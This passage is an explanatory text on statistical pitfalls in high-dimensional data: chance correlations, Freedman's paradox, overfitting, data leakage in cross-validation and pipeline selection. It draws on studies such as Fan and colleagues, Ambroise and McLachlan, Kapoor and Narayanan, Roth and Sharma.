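This ratio follows a Beta(1/2, (n − 2)/2) distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, as Gong, Zhang and Liu (2017) note in *Efficient test-based variable selection for high-dimensional linear models*. All n − 1 squares have the same expected share of the total, so r² averages 1/(n − 1). With n = 50, the standard deviation of r is therefore 1/7, or 0.14. A correlation beyond ±0.5 occurs in only about one sample in 4,600, but about two of 10,000 unrelated inputs will have one that strong.

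### The largest of p correlations

Let q(m) be the probability that one unrelated input has a correlation beyond ±m. If the inputs are also independent of one another, the probability that all p of them stay within ±m is [1 − q(m)]ᵖ. Setting this probability to one half and solving for m gives the median of the largest correlation. For p = 10,000, q(m) must be about 0.00007, and with n = 50 the exact distribution of the correlation gives m = 0.53. In 90% of samples, the largest correlation lies between 0.49 and 0.60.

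A common rough guide is

√(2 ln p / n).

The guide approximates the distribution of r as normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The probability of a value beyond ±m is then roughly e^(−nm²/2), and setting this equal to 1/p gives m ≈ √(2 ln p / n). For n = 50 and p = 10,000, m is about 0.61. The table compares the guide with the exact medians.

| Unrelated inputs (p) | Rough guide, n = 50 | Exact median, n = 50 | Exact median, n = 500 | Exact median, n = 5,000 |
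|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The guide's estimate is too high for two reasons. First, the expression e^(−nm²/2) overstates how often a bell curve produces extreme values. The largest of 10,000 such values is typically 3.98 standard deviations from the average, not 4.29, and correcting this lowers the estimate from 0.61 to 0.56. Second, a correlation cannot exceed 1, which makes large values rarer than a bell curve implies and lowers the estimate further, to 0.53. Fan, Guo and Hao (2010) proved in *Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression* that the guide becomes accurate when ln p is small compared with √n. That condition does not hold here, since ln p is 9.2 and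 √n is 7.1. With n = 10 and p = 1,000, the guide gives an impossible correlation of 1.18, while the exact median is 0.88.

Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derived a limit that always stays below 1:

√(1 − p^(−2/(n − 2))).

For n = 50 samples and p = 10,000 inputs, the limit is 0.56. When p is large, the largest chance correlation is unlikely to be much higher than this limit, however the inputs are distributed and however they depend on one another. This holds if the label is normally distributed and independent of all the inputs.

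Searching for related pairs of inputs produces even larger correlations, because 10,000 inputs form about 50 million pairs. With n = 50, the most similar pair typically has a correlation of about 0.70, even if all the inputs are unrelated.

### Combining several inputs

A model that combines inputs can match the label more closely than any single input can. Suppose the best unrelated input has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, which means it explains a quarter of the label's variance. The next input can then be chosen to explain as much of the remaining variance as possible. If each added input explains about a quarter of what remains, four inputs in total explain about 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.83.

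In *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, Fan and colleagues simulated this 1,000 times with 800 independent variables and 1,000 times with 6,400, using n = 60 throughout. They treated one variable as the label and recorded its largest correlation with any other. These correlations were higher with 6,400 variables than with 800, and the exact law gives medians of 0.48 and 0.42, respectively. The best combinations of four variables matched the label still more closely. With 6,400 variables, there are about 70 trillion sets of four, and the calculation above suggests a correlation of about 0.8 for the best one. They warned that a gene responsible for a disease could be practically indistinguishable from a combination of four irrelevant genes.

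The false fit also makes the remaining noise look smaller than it is. In simulations by Fan, Guo and Hao with n = 50, the usual estimate of the noise variance fell further below the true value as p rose from 10 to 5,000. With p = 1,000, the best single input typically has a correlation of 0.46, which makes the estimate about 0.46², or 21%, too low. Combining up to ten inputs made the error much larger, especially when the algorithm chose each input to complement the earlier ones. An analyst who underestimates the noise will overstate the statistical significance of everything in the model. The researchers recommend selecting inputs on one half of the data, estimating the noise on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results.

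### A yardstick for a claimed discovery

To judge a model with s inputs selected from p candidates, an analyst needs to know how well the best s inputs would fit by chance. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, worked out the distribution of R(s, p), the largest chance correlation between the outcome and any weighted combination of s inputs. For independent inputs and a large sample size n, nR² is distributed approximately like the sum of the s largest squares among p independent standard normal variables. The proof requires s ln(pn) to be much smaller than the seventh root of n.

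When inputs depend on one another, the distribution has no simple formula, but the researchers proved that a simulation can approximate it. The analyst keeps the real inputs, replaces the label with random numbers drawn from a bell curve, finds the s inputs that best fit these numbers and records the correlation. The analyst repeats this many times to see how well s inputs can fit pure noise. If the real model's correlation is below the 90th or 95th percentile of these results, its fit is no better than chance could produce.

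Fan, Shao and Zhou applied the yardstick to gene activity in 90 people. They predicted the activity of CHRNA6, a gene studied in connection with nicotine addiction, from 47,292 other measurements. They used the Lasso, a form of linear regression whose penalty selects inputs by setting most weights to zero. Ten-fold cross-validation chose a model with 25 inputs, whose fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the observed ones. The table compares this model and some smaller ones with chance.

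| Inputs in the model | Correlation with observed values | Median by chance | 90th percentile by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

The correlation of 0.92 is unimpressive because the best 25 of 47,292 inputs can fit random numbers almost perfectly. Only the models with two and three inputs exceeded the 90th percentile, and the three-input model did so narrowly. The researchers also compared ten model sizes, which made it more likely that at least one would succeed by chance.

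Fan and Zhou (2015), in *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions*, extended the benchmark to yes-or-no labels, using the likelihood of the data under the model instead of a correlation. They used data on 10,707 genes in 246 children from trials of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, to predict which patients would survive three years without a relapse or similar event. Cross-validation selected 40 genes, but their fit was no better than chance. The largest model that beat chance had 17 genes.

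The yardstick is stricter on some models than on others. It compares the selected inputs with the best-fitting set possible, but the Lasso does not search for that set, so a model that includes real causes can still fall below the yardstick. If a model does fall below it, the quality of its fit is not evidence of a discovery, but a good result on new data still could be.

### Freedman's experiment with noise

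In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed how an ordinary analysis can make noise look significant. He generated 100 rows of random numbers with 51 columns, made one column the label and used the other 50 as inputs. He fitted a regression on all 50 inputs and computed a p-value for each, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the input had no relationship with the label. He then fitted a second regression using only the inputs with a p-value below 0.25.

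Freedman repeated this only ten times, but Alexej (2017) reports 1,000 repetitions in the blog post *Freedman's paradox*. The first regression explained 50% of the label's variance on average, as expected, because the label is a random vector in 100 dimensions and the inputs span 50 of them. The overall test's p-value averaged 0.50, which is also expected when the inputs and label are unrelated.

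Screening keeps about a quarter of the noise inputs, which is 12 or 13 of them. The second regression explained only 31% of the variance, but it used far fewer inputs, so each one seemed much more useful. The average p-value of the overall test fell to 0.011. The test is valid only if the analyst chose the inputs without looking at the label, but the screening had used the label to choose them. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) repeats the experiment and finds that the overall p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 before screening, as they should be for noise, but not afterwards.

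Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, ran a similar experiment with 40 rows and 20 noise inputs. They used stepwise selection, which adds and removes inputs one at a time according to their p-values. The nominal 95% confidence intervals for the selected inputs contained the true effect, zero, only 42% of the time.

Selection also exaggerated a real but weak effect. When one input had a true effect of 0.05, its estimate averaged 0.168 in the models that included it, because the procedure usually selected the input only when chance had inflated the estimate. Averaging over all possible models, giving more weight to those the data supported, produced an estimate of 0.031 and restored the coverage of the intervals for noise inputs to about 95%. Lukacs and colleagues stress that stepwise selection is only one example, and that the problem comes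 from choosing a single best model from a small sample and drawing conclusions from that model alone.

### Fitting any set of labels

The 50% in Freedman's experiment would rise to 100% with enough inputs. The same is true of classification. A linear classifier gives each example the score

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. To fit n training examples perfectly, it is enough to find weights that give a score of +1 to every example in one class and −1 to every example in the other. This is a set of n equations with p unknowns. If p is at least n and the points are in general position, which here means that no row is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution for every possible set of labels.

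For example, suppose two rows have inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1). The weights −0.6 and 0.8 give them scores of +1 and −1, and the weights 0.2 and 0.4 give both a score of +1. Reversing the signs of each pair of weights produces the other two possible combinations of labels.

As p grows, the share of possible labellings that a linear classifier of this kind can fit rises abruptly from almost none to almost all. With 100 examples in general position, it can fit fewer than one in a million labellings when p = 25, exactly half when p = 50, about 98% when p = 60 and all of them when p = 100.

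When there are at least as many inputs as training examples, a perfect fit to the training data is therefore not evidence for or against a real relationship. Suppose a classifier has 25 training examples from each of two classes and assigns a new example to the class with the nearer average. The class averages differ by three standard deviations in one input, and every other input is independent noise. The classifier's accuracy on new data is about 86% with 100 inputs, 68% with 1,000 and 56% with 10,000. In all three cases, a linear classifier could fit the 50 training labels perfectly. It could also do so if the labels were random, but its accuracy on new data would then be 50%.

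Predictions get worse because the classifier estimates two averages for every input, and the small errors in the averages for thousands of useless inputs add up. Fan and colleagues call this noise accumulation. It weakens predictions even when no single chance correlation is large.

### Smoothing with many inputs

Smoothing time series further increases the chance correlations that come from having many inputs. With 100 raw values and 1,000 unrelated inputs, the largest correlation with the label is typically 0.33. Replacing every column, including the label, with ten-term averages leaves the equivalent of about 15 independent values and raises the largest correlation to roughly 0.75.

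Smoothing can also average across similar inputs instead of across time. To predict the label for a new example, a model can average the labels of the training examples with the most similar inputs. Methods that fill in a missing value from similar rows work the same way. Both rely on the average being local, meaning that the examples in it closely resemble the new one.

With many inputs, a region that holds only 10% of the data can span most of each input's range. Suppose points are spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1, and a smaller cube inside it holds 10% of them. In d dimensions, a cube with sides of length a has a volume of aᵈ, so a must equal 0.1^(1/d). The smaller cube spans 10% of the axis in one dimension, 32% of each axis in two dimensions, 79% in 10 and 98% in 100.

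Suppose there are 10 inputs and the label equals the first one, which runs from 0 to 1. A cube holding 10% of the points covers 79% of that input's range. The average label inside the cube is about 0.40 when the cube is at the low end of the range and 0.60 when it is at the high end. Local averaging therefore shrinks the label's range by four-fifths, from 1 to about 0.2, even though the label contains no noise.

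A smaller cube doesn't solve the problem, because it would contain too few examples. A cube that spans 10% of each of 10 axes contains one ten-billionth of the volume, so the analyst would need ten billion examples to expect one inside it. Distances also become less informative as dimensions are added. The squared distance between two random points in the large cube varies by about 37% of its average in 10 dimensions, but by less than 4% in 1,000 dimensions. At that point, the nearest neighbours are hardly closer than other points.

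One alternative is to smooth the label against each input separately and add up the results. Each average then stays local because it involves only one axis. However, such a model cannot represent effects that depend on two inputs together, such as a drug being harmful only in combination with another.

### Whether more data solves the problem

Adding rows to a dataset reduces the largest chance correlation roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rows, while adding columns raises it roughly in proportion to √(ln p), where p is the number of columns. Rows have the stronger effect, so keeping the typical maximum down to 0.1 takes about 1,600 rows for 10,000 unrelated inputs and only about 2,500 rows for a million. Adding rows therefore largely solves the problem of chance correlation for single inputs, provided that the new rows are independent examples. It helps much less with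 local averages, because the number of rows they need grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Real relationships are easier to find if the truth is sparse, meaning that only a few inputs affect the label. Fan, Guo and Hao give the example of a label equal to 2X₁ + 0.3X₂ plus noise, where the inputs and the noise all have a variance of 1. The first input has a correlation of 0.89 with the label, which stands out even among 10,000 inputs and 50 examples. Once the model has accounted for it, the second has a correlation of 0.29 with the remainder. With 50 examples, a noise input will probably take its place because the chance maximum is 0.53, but with 500 examples that maximum falls to 0.18, well below the second input's correlation.

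Fan, Shao and Zhou tested the Lasso on data in which four of 400 inputs affected the label and all the inputs were mixtures of a smaller number of hidden variables. The table shows how often the Lasso's fit failed to beat their threshold, the 95th percentile of fits expected by chance.

| Examples | 120 hidden variables | 200 hidden variables | 360 hidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 60% | 40% |
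| 120 | 66% | 34% | 20% |
| 160 | 20% | 5% | 3% |

Sixty extra examples made a large difference. Fewer hidden variables worsened the results because the inputs became more alike, which made it harder for the Lasso to separate the real inputs from their substitutes.

Correlations among the inputs can reduce the largest chance correlation with the label, because similar columns provide fewer separate opportunities for a match. If every pair of inputs has the same correlation ρ, an approximation by Gong and colleagues splits each input's chance correlation into an individual part, multiplied by √(1 − ρ), and a part common to all inputs. With n = 50 and p = 10,000, the typical maximum falls from 0.53 for uncorrelated inputs to about 0.32 when ρ = 0.8. But if the common part happens to be large, thousands of inputs will show similar misleading correlations with the label.

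The largest chance correlation falls less when only some of the inputs are correlated with one another. When Fan, Shao and Zhou gave half of 1,000 inputs correlations of 0.8 with one another, the maximum changed little because the other 500 were still independent. For 50 examples, the typical maximum is 0.44 with 500 independent inputs and 0.46 with 1,000.

Real data often lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the table has columns. If 10,000 columns are exact mixtures of five hidden variables, even the best combination of all the columns explains on average only 5/49, or about 10%, of an unrelated label's variance when n = 50. Because the rows vary in only five dimensions, a linear classifier can't fit every labelling. Local averages also work better, because neighbours need to be close in only those five dimensions. However, measurement noise usually moves the rows slightly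 off the surface in every direction, and an unrestricted classifier can use these small differences to fit any labels again. Rescaling every principal component to the same variance makes this easier, because it enlarges the directions that contain mostly noise.

Adding columns can also introduce real correlations that mislead, and adding rows does not remove them. Fan and colleagues used the Lasso to predict the activity of one gene from 12,718 others in 148 prostate cancer samples, and it selected 37 genes. The model's prediction errors were more strongly correlated with the other genes than they were after the researchers shuffled the rows, so chance alone did not explain the correlations. Some of those genes may be real predictors that the Lasso missed, while others may reflect an unmeasured influence on both the gene and the errors. A larger sample would make the estimates of these correlations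 more precise but would not by itself distinguish between the two explanations.

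## Selecting features or models before the test, and how much it inflates accuracy

Chance correlations should vanish in new examples, so a test on held-out data should expose them. It can't if the analyst has already used that data to choose the features.

### Choosing 100 of 5,000 noise variables

Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman demonstrate the effect of selecting features before cross-validation in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009). They simulate 50 cases in two equal classes and 5,000 variables that are pure noise, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50%. They pick the 100 variables most strongly correlated with the class across all 50 cases. They then cross-validate a classifier on those variables, which gives each held-out case the class of the most similar training case. Over 50 simulations, the cross-validated error averages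 3%.

The selection used the held-out cases, even though the classifier never trained on them. With n = 50, the best 100 of 5,000 unrelated variables typically all have correlations beyond about ±0.33, with an average size of 0.37. If each is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with signs reversed where necessary to make every correlation positive, the chosen variables average +0.37 in one class and −0.37 in the other. These averages include the held-out cases. For a held-out case, the 100 variables therefore add up to about +37 or −37, with a standard deviation of about 9, so the sum almost always identifies the class. For a new case, the sum is centred on zero whatever the class.

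The remedy is to repeat the selection for every fold, using only that fold's training cases. The chosen variables then have no systematic relationship with the held-out cases, and the estimated error returns to about 50%.

### Gene-expression studies

The same mistake affected published cancer research. Several groups reported that two or three genes could classify tissue samples with few or no errors, but their error estimates did not account for the selection of those genes. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) re-examined two well-known datasets in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*.

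| Dataset | Samples | Genes | Error, selection on all samples | Error, selection within each fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tumours and normal tissue | 62 | 2,000 | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Two types of leukaemia | 72 | 7,129 | 0% | about 5% |

The low and higher errors are not perfectly comparable, because the low ones come from holding out one sample at a time with three genes, while the higher ones come from ten-fold cross-validation and, in the colon data, more than seven genes. The higher errors may be slightly too low, because the researchers first used all the samples to cut each dataset to 400 genes and accepted a small bias. But a stricter check on the colon data, using a different classifier, supports the higher errors. Selecting genes and training on half the samples, then testing on the other half, gave an error of at least 17.5%.

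The colon genes did contain real information, since always guessing "tumour" would be wrong for 35% of the samples. Selecting genes before the test made this real result look better than it was, but it can also produce a perfect result even when the genes have no real relationship to the classes. According to *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a section of an online textbook, Ambroise and McLachlan could still get zero error in one case after scrambling the class labels.

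### Eight types of leakage

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered 22 papers that had documented such errors in 294 studies across 17 fields, and sorted the errors into eight types in three groups.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data mix | No test set | A researcher reports accuracy on the training data |
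| | Joint preprocessing | A researcher duplicates rare cases and then splits the data |
| | Joint feature selection | The 100 noise variables above |
| | Duplicates | The same record is in both parts |
| Illegitimate feature | A stand-in for the outcome | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Test data differ from the cases of interest | Temporal leakage | The training data include dates after the test period |
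| | Dependent examples | One patient's tissue images are in both parts, but the claim concerns new patients |
| | Biased test sample | A study of autism excludes borderline cases |

The last type, a biased test sample, stretches the usual meaning of leakage because it doesn't have to pass any information to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also leads to overestimates of performance.

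Princeton University's running list of papers with leakage, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests this is a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the studies sampled. But the rate varies widely. One review found pitfalls in 156 of 171 legal studies, and another found them in 11 of 58 software engineering studies.

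Kapoor and Narayanan measured how much results changed without the leak in civil war prediction, where they could check the code and data of 12 papers. They found errors in only four, the same four that claimed complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a standard linear method for yes-or-no labels. After correction, the complex models had no advantage in three of these papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

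### Two measurements from 2026

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) compared clean and leaky workflows on 2,047 public datasets with yes-or-no labels to find out which faults do the most damage. The datasets had a median of 1,901 rows and 18 columns. Both workflows used the same five folds, and most experiments used logistic regression and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Roth treats differences in AUC below 0.003 as possible effects of the random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator.

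Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, made 600 paired comparisons, covering five faults, eight datasets, three types of model and five random splits. The datasets, six public and two synthetic, had 150 to 6,366 rows. Sharma added at least 150 noise columns to test feature selection and a meaningless category to test target encoding, a way of turning categories into numbers, so that some of the gains could only be false. Sharma reports percentage points, which the table converts to AUC units (one point is 0.01).

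| Fault | Average change in AUC, Roth | Average change in AUC, Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling with all the data | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling gaps with medians of all the data | – | −0.001 |
| PCA on all the data | +0.001 | – |
| Feature selection with all the labels | +0.001 on typical tables, +0.018 if p/n is above 0.1 | +0.019 |
| Target encoding with all the labels | +0.021 | +0.024 |
| Copies of test rows in the training data | +0.013 to +0.026 | +0.015 |
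| Choosing the best of ten models by test score | +0.040 | – |
| Choosing the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 | – |

Faults inflate the score when they involve the test labels, or the test rows together with their labels, but barely change it when they involve only the test inputs. The two studies agree closely where they overlap, although Sharma's averages are uncertain because they come from only eight datasets. The 95% interval for target encoding, for example, runs from 0.006 to 0.049.

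These averages are far smaller than the error in the textbook example, which had 100 variables per case and no signal, whereas Roth's median dataset has about 100 rows per column. Where the number of columns approached the number of rows, selecting features before the split added as much as 0.10. The effect also depends on how far the clean model is from a perfect score. Target encoding added 0.098 on a survey of extramarital affairs, where the clean AUC was 0.70, and almost nothing on a wine dataset, where the clean AUC was already 0.997.

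The inflation also depends on the type of model. In Sharma's tests, early feature selection added about 0.025 for logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers but only 0.007 for random forests, perhaps because forests can ignore many useless columns.

### Choosing a model or a seed by its test score

Choosing a model by its test score has the same effect as choosing features with the test labels, even if every candidate was trained only on the training data. This is the data mining error again, because the best score may be partly due to luck. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the model on further splits of the training data.

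In Roth's experiment, the leaky workflow tried ten of 19 model configurations on the test set and kept the best, while the clean workflow picked one at random. The gain of 0.040 therefore includes some real improvement, because the best of ten models is often better than a random one. Roth used the gain from choosing among seeds to estimate that luck accounted for about 90% of the gain from choosing among models at typical dataset sizes, but only about 10% with 10,000 rows.

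The size of the gain is also approximate. When the leaky workflow had only one configuration to try, both workflows were choosing at random, so the difference should have averaged zero. It averaged −0.021, which is too large to be chance across 2,047 datasets. The two workflows probably measured performance slightly differently.

The effect of seeds is easier to isolate, because changing the seed does not make a method better. If the scores from different seeds follow a bell curve, the best of 5, 10 and 100 scores is on average 1.16, 1.54 and 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. For random forests, Roth measured gains of 0.012, 0.016 and 0.026, which match what luck alone would give if the standard deviation were 0.0104. Logistic regression gained nothing, because it reaches the same solution with every seed.

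These results are hard to reconcile with the gain of 0.045 for the best of ten seeds in a separate experiment by Roth. The smaller numbers are a safer guide to the usual inflation because they fit the theory and are reported separately for the two models.

More data reduces the role of luck, but it is unclear how much is enough. When Roth varied the number of rows, the gain from choosing among seeds fell from 0.137 with 50 rows to 0.059 with 2,000 and 0.007 with 5,000. The last drop is much steeper than the 1/√n rule predicts. Roth also switched from 239 datasets to a different group of 152 larger ones at that point, which may explain part of the drop.

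The usual error bars do little to reveal inflated accuracy. Roth computed 95% confidence intervals from the variation between five folds, but only 55% of them contained the AUC measured on a large separate sample. One reason is that the folds share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent.

### Target encoding

Most models need numeric inputs, so an analyst has to convert categories such as postcodes into numbers. Target encoding replaces each category with the average label of its examples. If 3 of the 10 customers in a postcode cancelled their contracts, every customer there gets the value 0.3. This condenses thousands of postcodes into one column, but each customer's own label becomes part of that customer's input.

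Suppose the categories have no relationship with the label and each contains c examples. If the labels are independent with variance σ², a category's average has a variance of σ²/c. Its covariance with any one of its labels is also σ²/c, because that label has a weight of 1/c. The correlation between the encoded column and the label is therefore

(σ²/c) / (σ × σ/√c) = 1/√c.

A meaningless category ends up with a correlation of 0.71 if it has two examples, 0.45 if it has five and 0.14 if it has 50. If the analyst encodes before splitting, the correlation is present in the test rows too, so the test appears to confirm it. Sharma varied the size of the categories and measured the gain in AUC for logistic regression:

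| Examples per category | Correlation from the formula | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.006 |

Analysts often pull the averages of small categories towards the overall average to make them less noisy, but this does not remove the leak. If all the categories are the same size, every average moves the same fraction of the way towards the overall average, so the correlation is unchanged.

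Keeping each person's rows together in one fold does not prevent leakage from inflating accuracy. In *bioLeak*, Korkmaz (2026) simulated 40 people with three measurements each and assigned each person to a single fold. Adding a column with each person's average outcome raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.92.

A safe version computes each training row's value from the other training rows in its category and each test row's value only from training rows. Sharma used this version for the clean comparison.

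### Copied and synthetic rows

A test row with a copy in the training data is easy to classify. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, finds the copy at a distance of zero and repeats its label. If 20% of the test rows have copies and the classifier classifies 70% of the others correctly, its measured accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%.

Duplicate rows raise scores most for models that can fit individual examples. Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data added 0.026 to the AUC of Sharma's random forests but less than 0.007 to that of logistic regression. When Roth made a tenth of the rows duplicates, single decision trees showed the strongest effect of six methods, and naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each column separately, showed the weakest.

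Analysts often create copies deliberately. If only a few customers cancel, a model may neglect them, so the analyst repeats their rows until the classes are balanced. SMOTE is a popular alternative that creates new rows instead. It takes a rare example x and one of its nearest neighbours x′ from the same class, and places a synthetic example at a random point between them:

x + u(x′ − x), with u drawn at random between 0 and 1.

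An analyst can balance a dataset by copying rows from the smaller class or by using SMOTE, which creates new rows by interpolating between existing ones. If the analyst does either before splitting the data, rows copied or interpolated from test rows end up in the training data. Roth found that SMOTE inflated results as much as copying did on 777 unbalanced datasets.

Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, studied SMOTE on a widely used dataset of 7,043 telephone customers, 27% of whom had left the company. SMOTE creates each synthetic row from two real rows, called its parents. About 36% of the synthetic training rows had at least one parent in the test set. This is the rate expected by chance, because if each parent has an 80% chance of being in the training set, the probability that at least one is in the test set is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

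Roy ran ten classifiers with 15 seeds each and measured F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged customers who really left) with recall R (the share of leavers whom the model flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Roy's main result, that the leaky workflow raised F1 by 13.1 points, is an average over runs that used SMOTE and an equal number that used class weighting. With SMOTE, the leaky workflow raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.84, or 26 points. With class weighting, which makes errors on rare examples count for more and, unlike SMOTE, creates no new rows, F1 stayed at 0.57.

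Applying SMOTE before the split also changed the test set, so memorisation does not account for all 26 points. Half of the test rows were now leavers, many of them synthetic. A classifier that flags 80% of leavers and 27% of the customers who stay has an F1 of 0.63 when 27% of customers leave and 0.77 when half do. For logistic regression, Roy measured an F1 of 0.63 in the clean workflow and 0.78 in the leaky one, so the larger share of leavers could explain nearly all of that increase.

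Averaged over runs with SMOTE and with class weighting, the AUC rose by 5.4 points. The AUC does not depend on the mix of classes, so there was leakage as well. Some of the rise may still come from the synthetic test rows, which can be easier to classify than rows from real customers.

### Preprocessing that ignores the labels

Scaling a column or dropping one that barely varies does not require the labels. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman consider such steps safe before cross-validation, such as keeping the 1,000 variables with the highest variance across all the samples. Moscovich and Rosset (2019) dispute this in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*. According to Sharma's summary of their results, filtering by variance, merging rare categories and rescaling can all bias validation, making a model look either better or worse than it is.

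Merging rare categories shows how both can happen. Suppose an analyst predicts house prices from the street and merges all streets with only one recorded sale into an "other" category. For a house on a street with its own category, the model predicts that street's average price, and for a house in "other" it predicts roughly the overall average. Let σ² be the variance of prices within a street and τ² the variance of the street averages.

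Suppose an analyst merges streets with only one sale into an "other" category, counting sales before splitting the data and without using prices. A street with two sales, one of them held out for validation, keeps its own category, and the model predicts the held-out price from the one remaining sale. Both prices vary around the street's average with variance σ², so the expected squared error is 2σ². In real use, a new house on a street with one recorded sale would fall into "other", where the expected squared error is τ² + σ², with τ² the variance of the street averages. If τ² = 4 and σ² = 1, the validation error for such houses is 2, but the true error is 5. If τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, the validation error is 8 and the true error is still 5.

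This bias affects only streets with exactly two sales. If they account for 2% of the rows, the overall error shifts by just 0.06. The shift could be substantial in a small table with many rare categories.

The studies by Roth and Sharma cover situations where such effects should be small. Most of their tables have many more rows than columns, and a single row among 1,901 has little influence on a column's average or median. Even with 50 rows, scaling all the data together added only 0.005 in Roth's tests. When Roth combined scaling, encoding and PCA on all the data, the AUC was 0.007 lower than with clean preprocessing, so the bias slightly understated performance, whereas the usual concern is that it will be overstated.

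Biases in opposite directions can also average out to nearly zero. In Sharma's data, filling in missing values with medians computed from all the data changed the AUC by −0.0065 to +0.0014, depending on the dataset.

The results are compatible. Moscovich and Rosset showed that preprocessing without labels can bias validation, while Roth and Sharma found that scaling and a few other common steps rarely bias it noticeably in ordinary tabular data. Neither reports a test of variance filtering or of merging rare categories.

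Their findings also don't apply to some steps that look harmless, such as two-sided smoothing before a forecast. Filling in missing values is riskier when the method predicts them from other columns, because the label may be one of those columns. Three of the four flawed civil-war papers had problems with filled-in data. One filled the gaps in the training and test data together, and the other two incorrectly reused a dataset whose gaps someone had already filled.

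### Random splits and changes over time

Most of Roth's experiments and all of Sharma's assign rows to the training and test data at random. A random split lets the model train on rows recorded after those it is tested on, which inflates accuracy if conditions change over time. This affects both the clean and leaky workflows, so comparing them does not reveal it.

Suppose a machine's temperature follows a random walk whose daily steps have a variance of 1. If a random split puts a Wednesday in the test data and the Tuesday and Thursday around it in the training data, the average of those two days' temperatures predicts Wednesday's with an error variance of 0.5. In real use, the model has only past data, and a forecast ten days ahead has an error variance of 10, which is 20 times as large.

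Roth measured the effect on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps by comparing random splits with chronological splits, using training sets of the same size. Random splits raised AUC by 0.023 on average, but they raised it in only eight of the 14 datasets. For credit-card fraud, the difference was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows and 0.013 on the full 284,000, so the average is a rough guide at best. In 92 datasets of currency prices, where Roth expected no usable pattern over time, the average difference was −0.006.

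Korkmaz recommends splitting such data chronologically and, in some cases, leaving a gap between the training and test periods. If the label records whether a customer leaves within 30 days, labels from the 30 days before the test period depend on events during the test period. Leaving those days out of the training data prevents this leakage.

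## Choosing among many defensible pipelines

An analyst who keeps the training and test data apart at every step can still report a false relationship by running many sound pipelines and choosing one after seeing the results.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new shift pattern affects infections. The analyst can keep, delete or cap extreme values, and can handle missing values by deleting the row, filling in the average or predicting the value from other columns. The analyst can also count infections per day, week or month, and choose whether to take logarithms and whether to adjust for patients' ages. Each option is easy to defend, and together they make 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 pipelines.

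If the shift pattern has no effect, 20 independent pipelines, like 20 independent tests at the 5% level, have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. But pipelines that process the same data are not independent. Take a test statistic that adds up one contribution from each row and divides the sum by its standard deviation. One pipeline uses all n rows, and another deletes some at random and keeps m. The two sums share m contributions, so the correlation between the statistics is

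m / √(n × m) = √(m/n).

Deleting 10% of the rows leaves a correlation of 0.95, and deleting half leaves 0.71. The table shows how the risk falls, assuming that every pair of the 20 pipelines has the same correlation and that the statistics follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between pipelines | Chance of at least one false alarm | Equivalent number of independent pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 20 |
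| 0.5 | 42% | 11 |
| 0.8 | 22% | 5 |
| 1 | 5% | 1 |

A longer search can cancel this protection. With a correlation of 0.8, 1,000 pipelines have a 57% chance of producing a false alarm.

The false-alarm rate can rise even if the analyst runs only one test. Suppose the analyst plots the infections, sees a larger difference at weekends than on weekdays, and tests only the weekends. If both comparisons are equally precise, the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, the same as if the analyst had tested both, because the analyst used the plot to pick the larger difference. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths. Deliberately searching for an analysis with a p-value below 0.05 is called p-hacking.

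### Multiverse analysis and the human evidence

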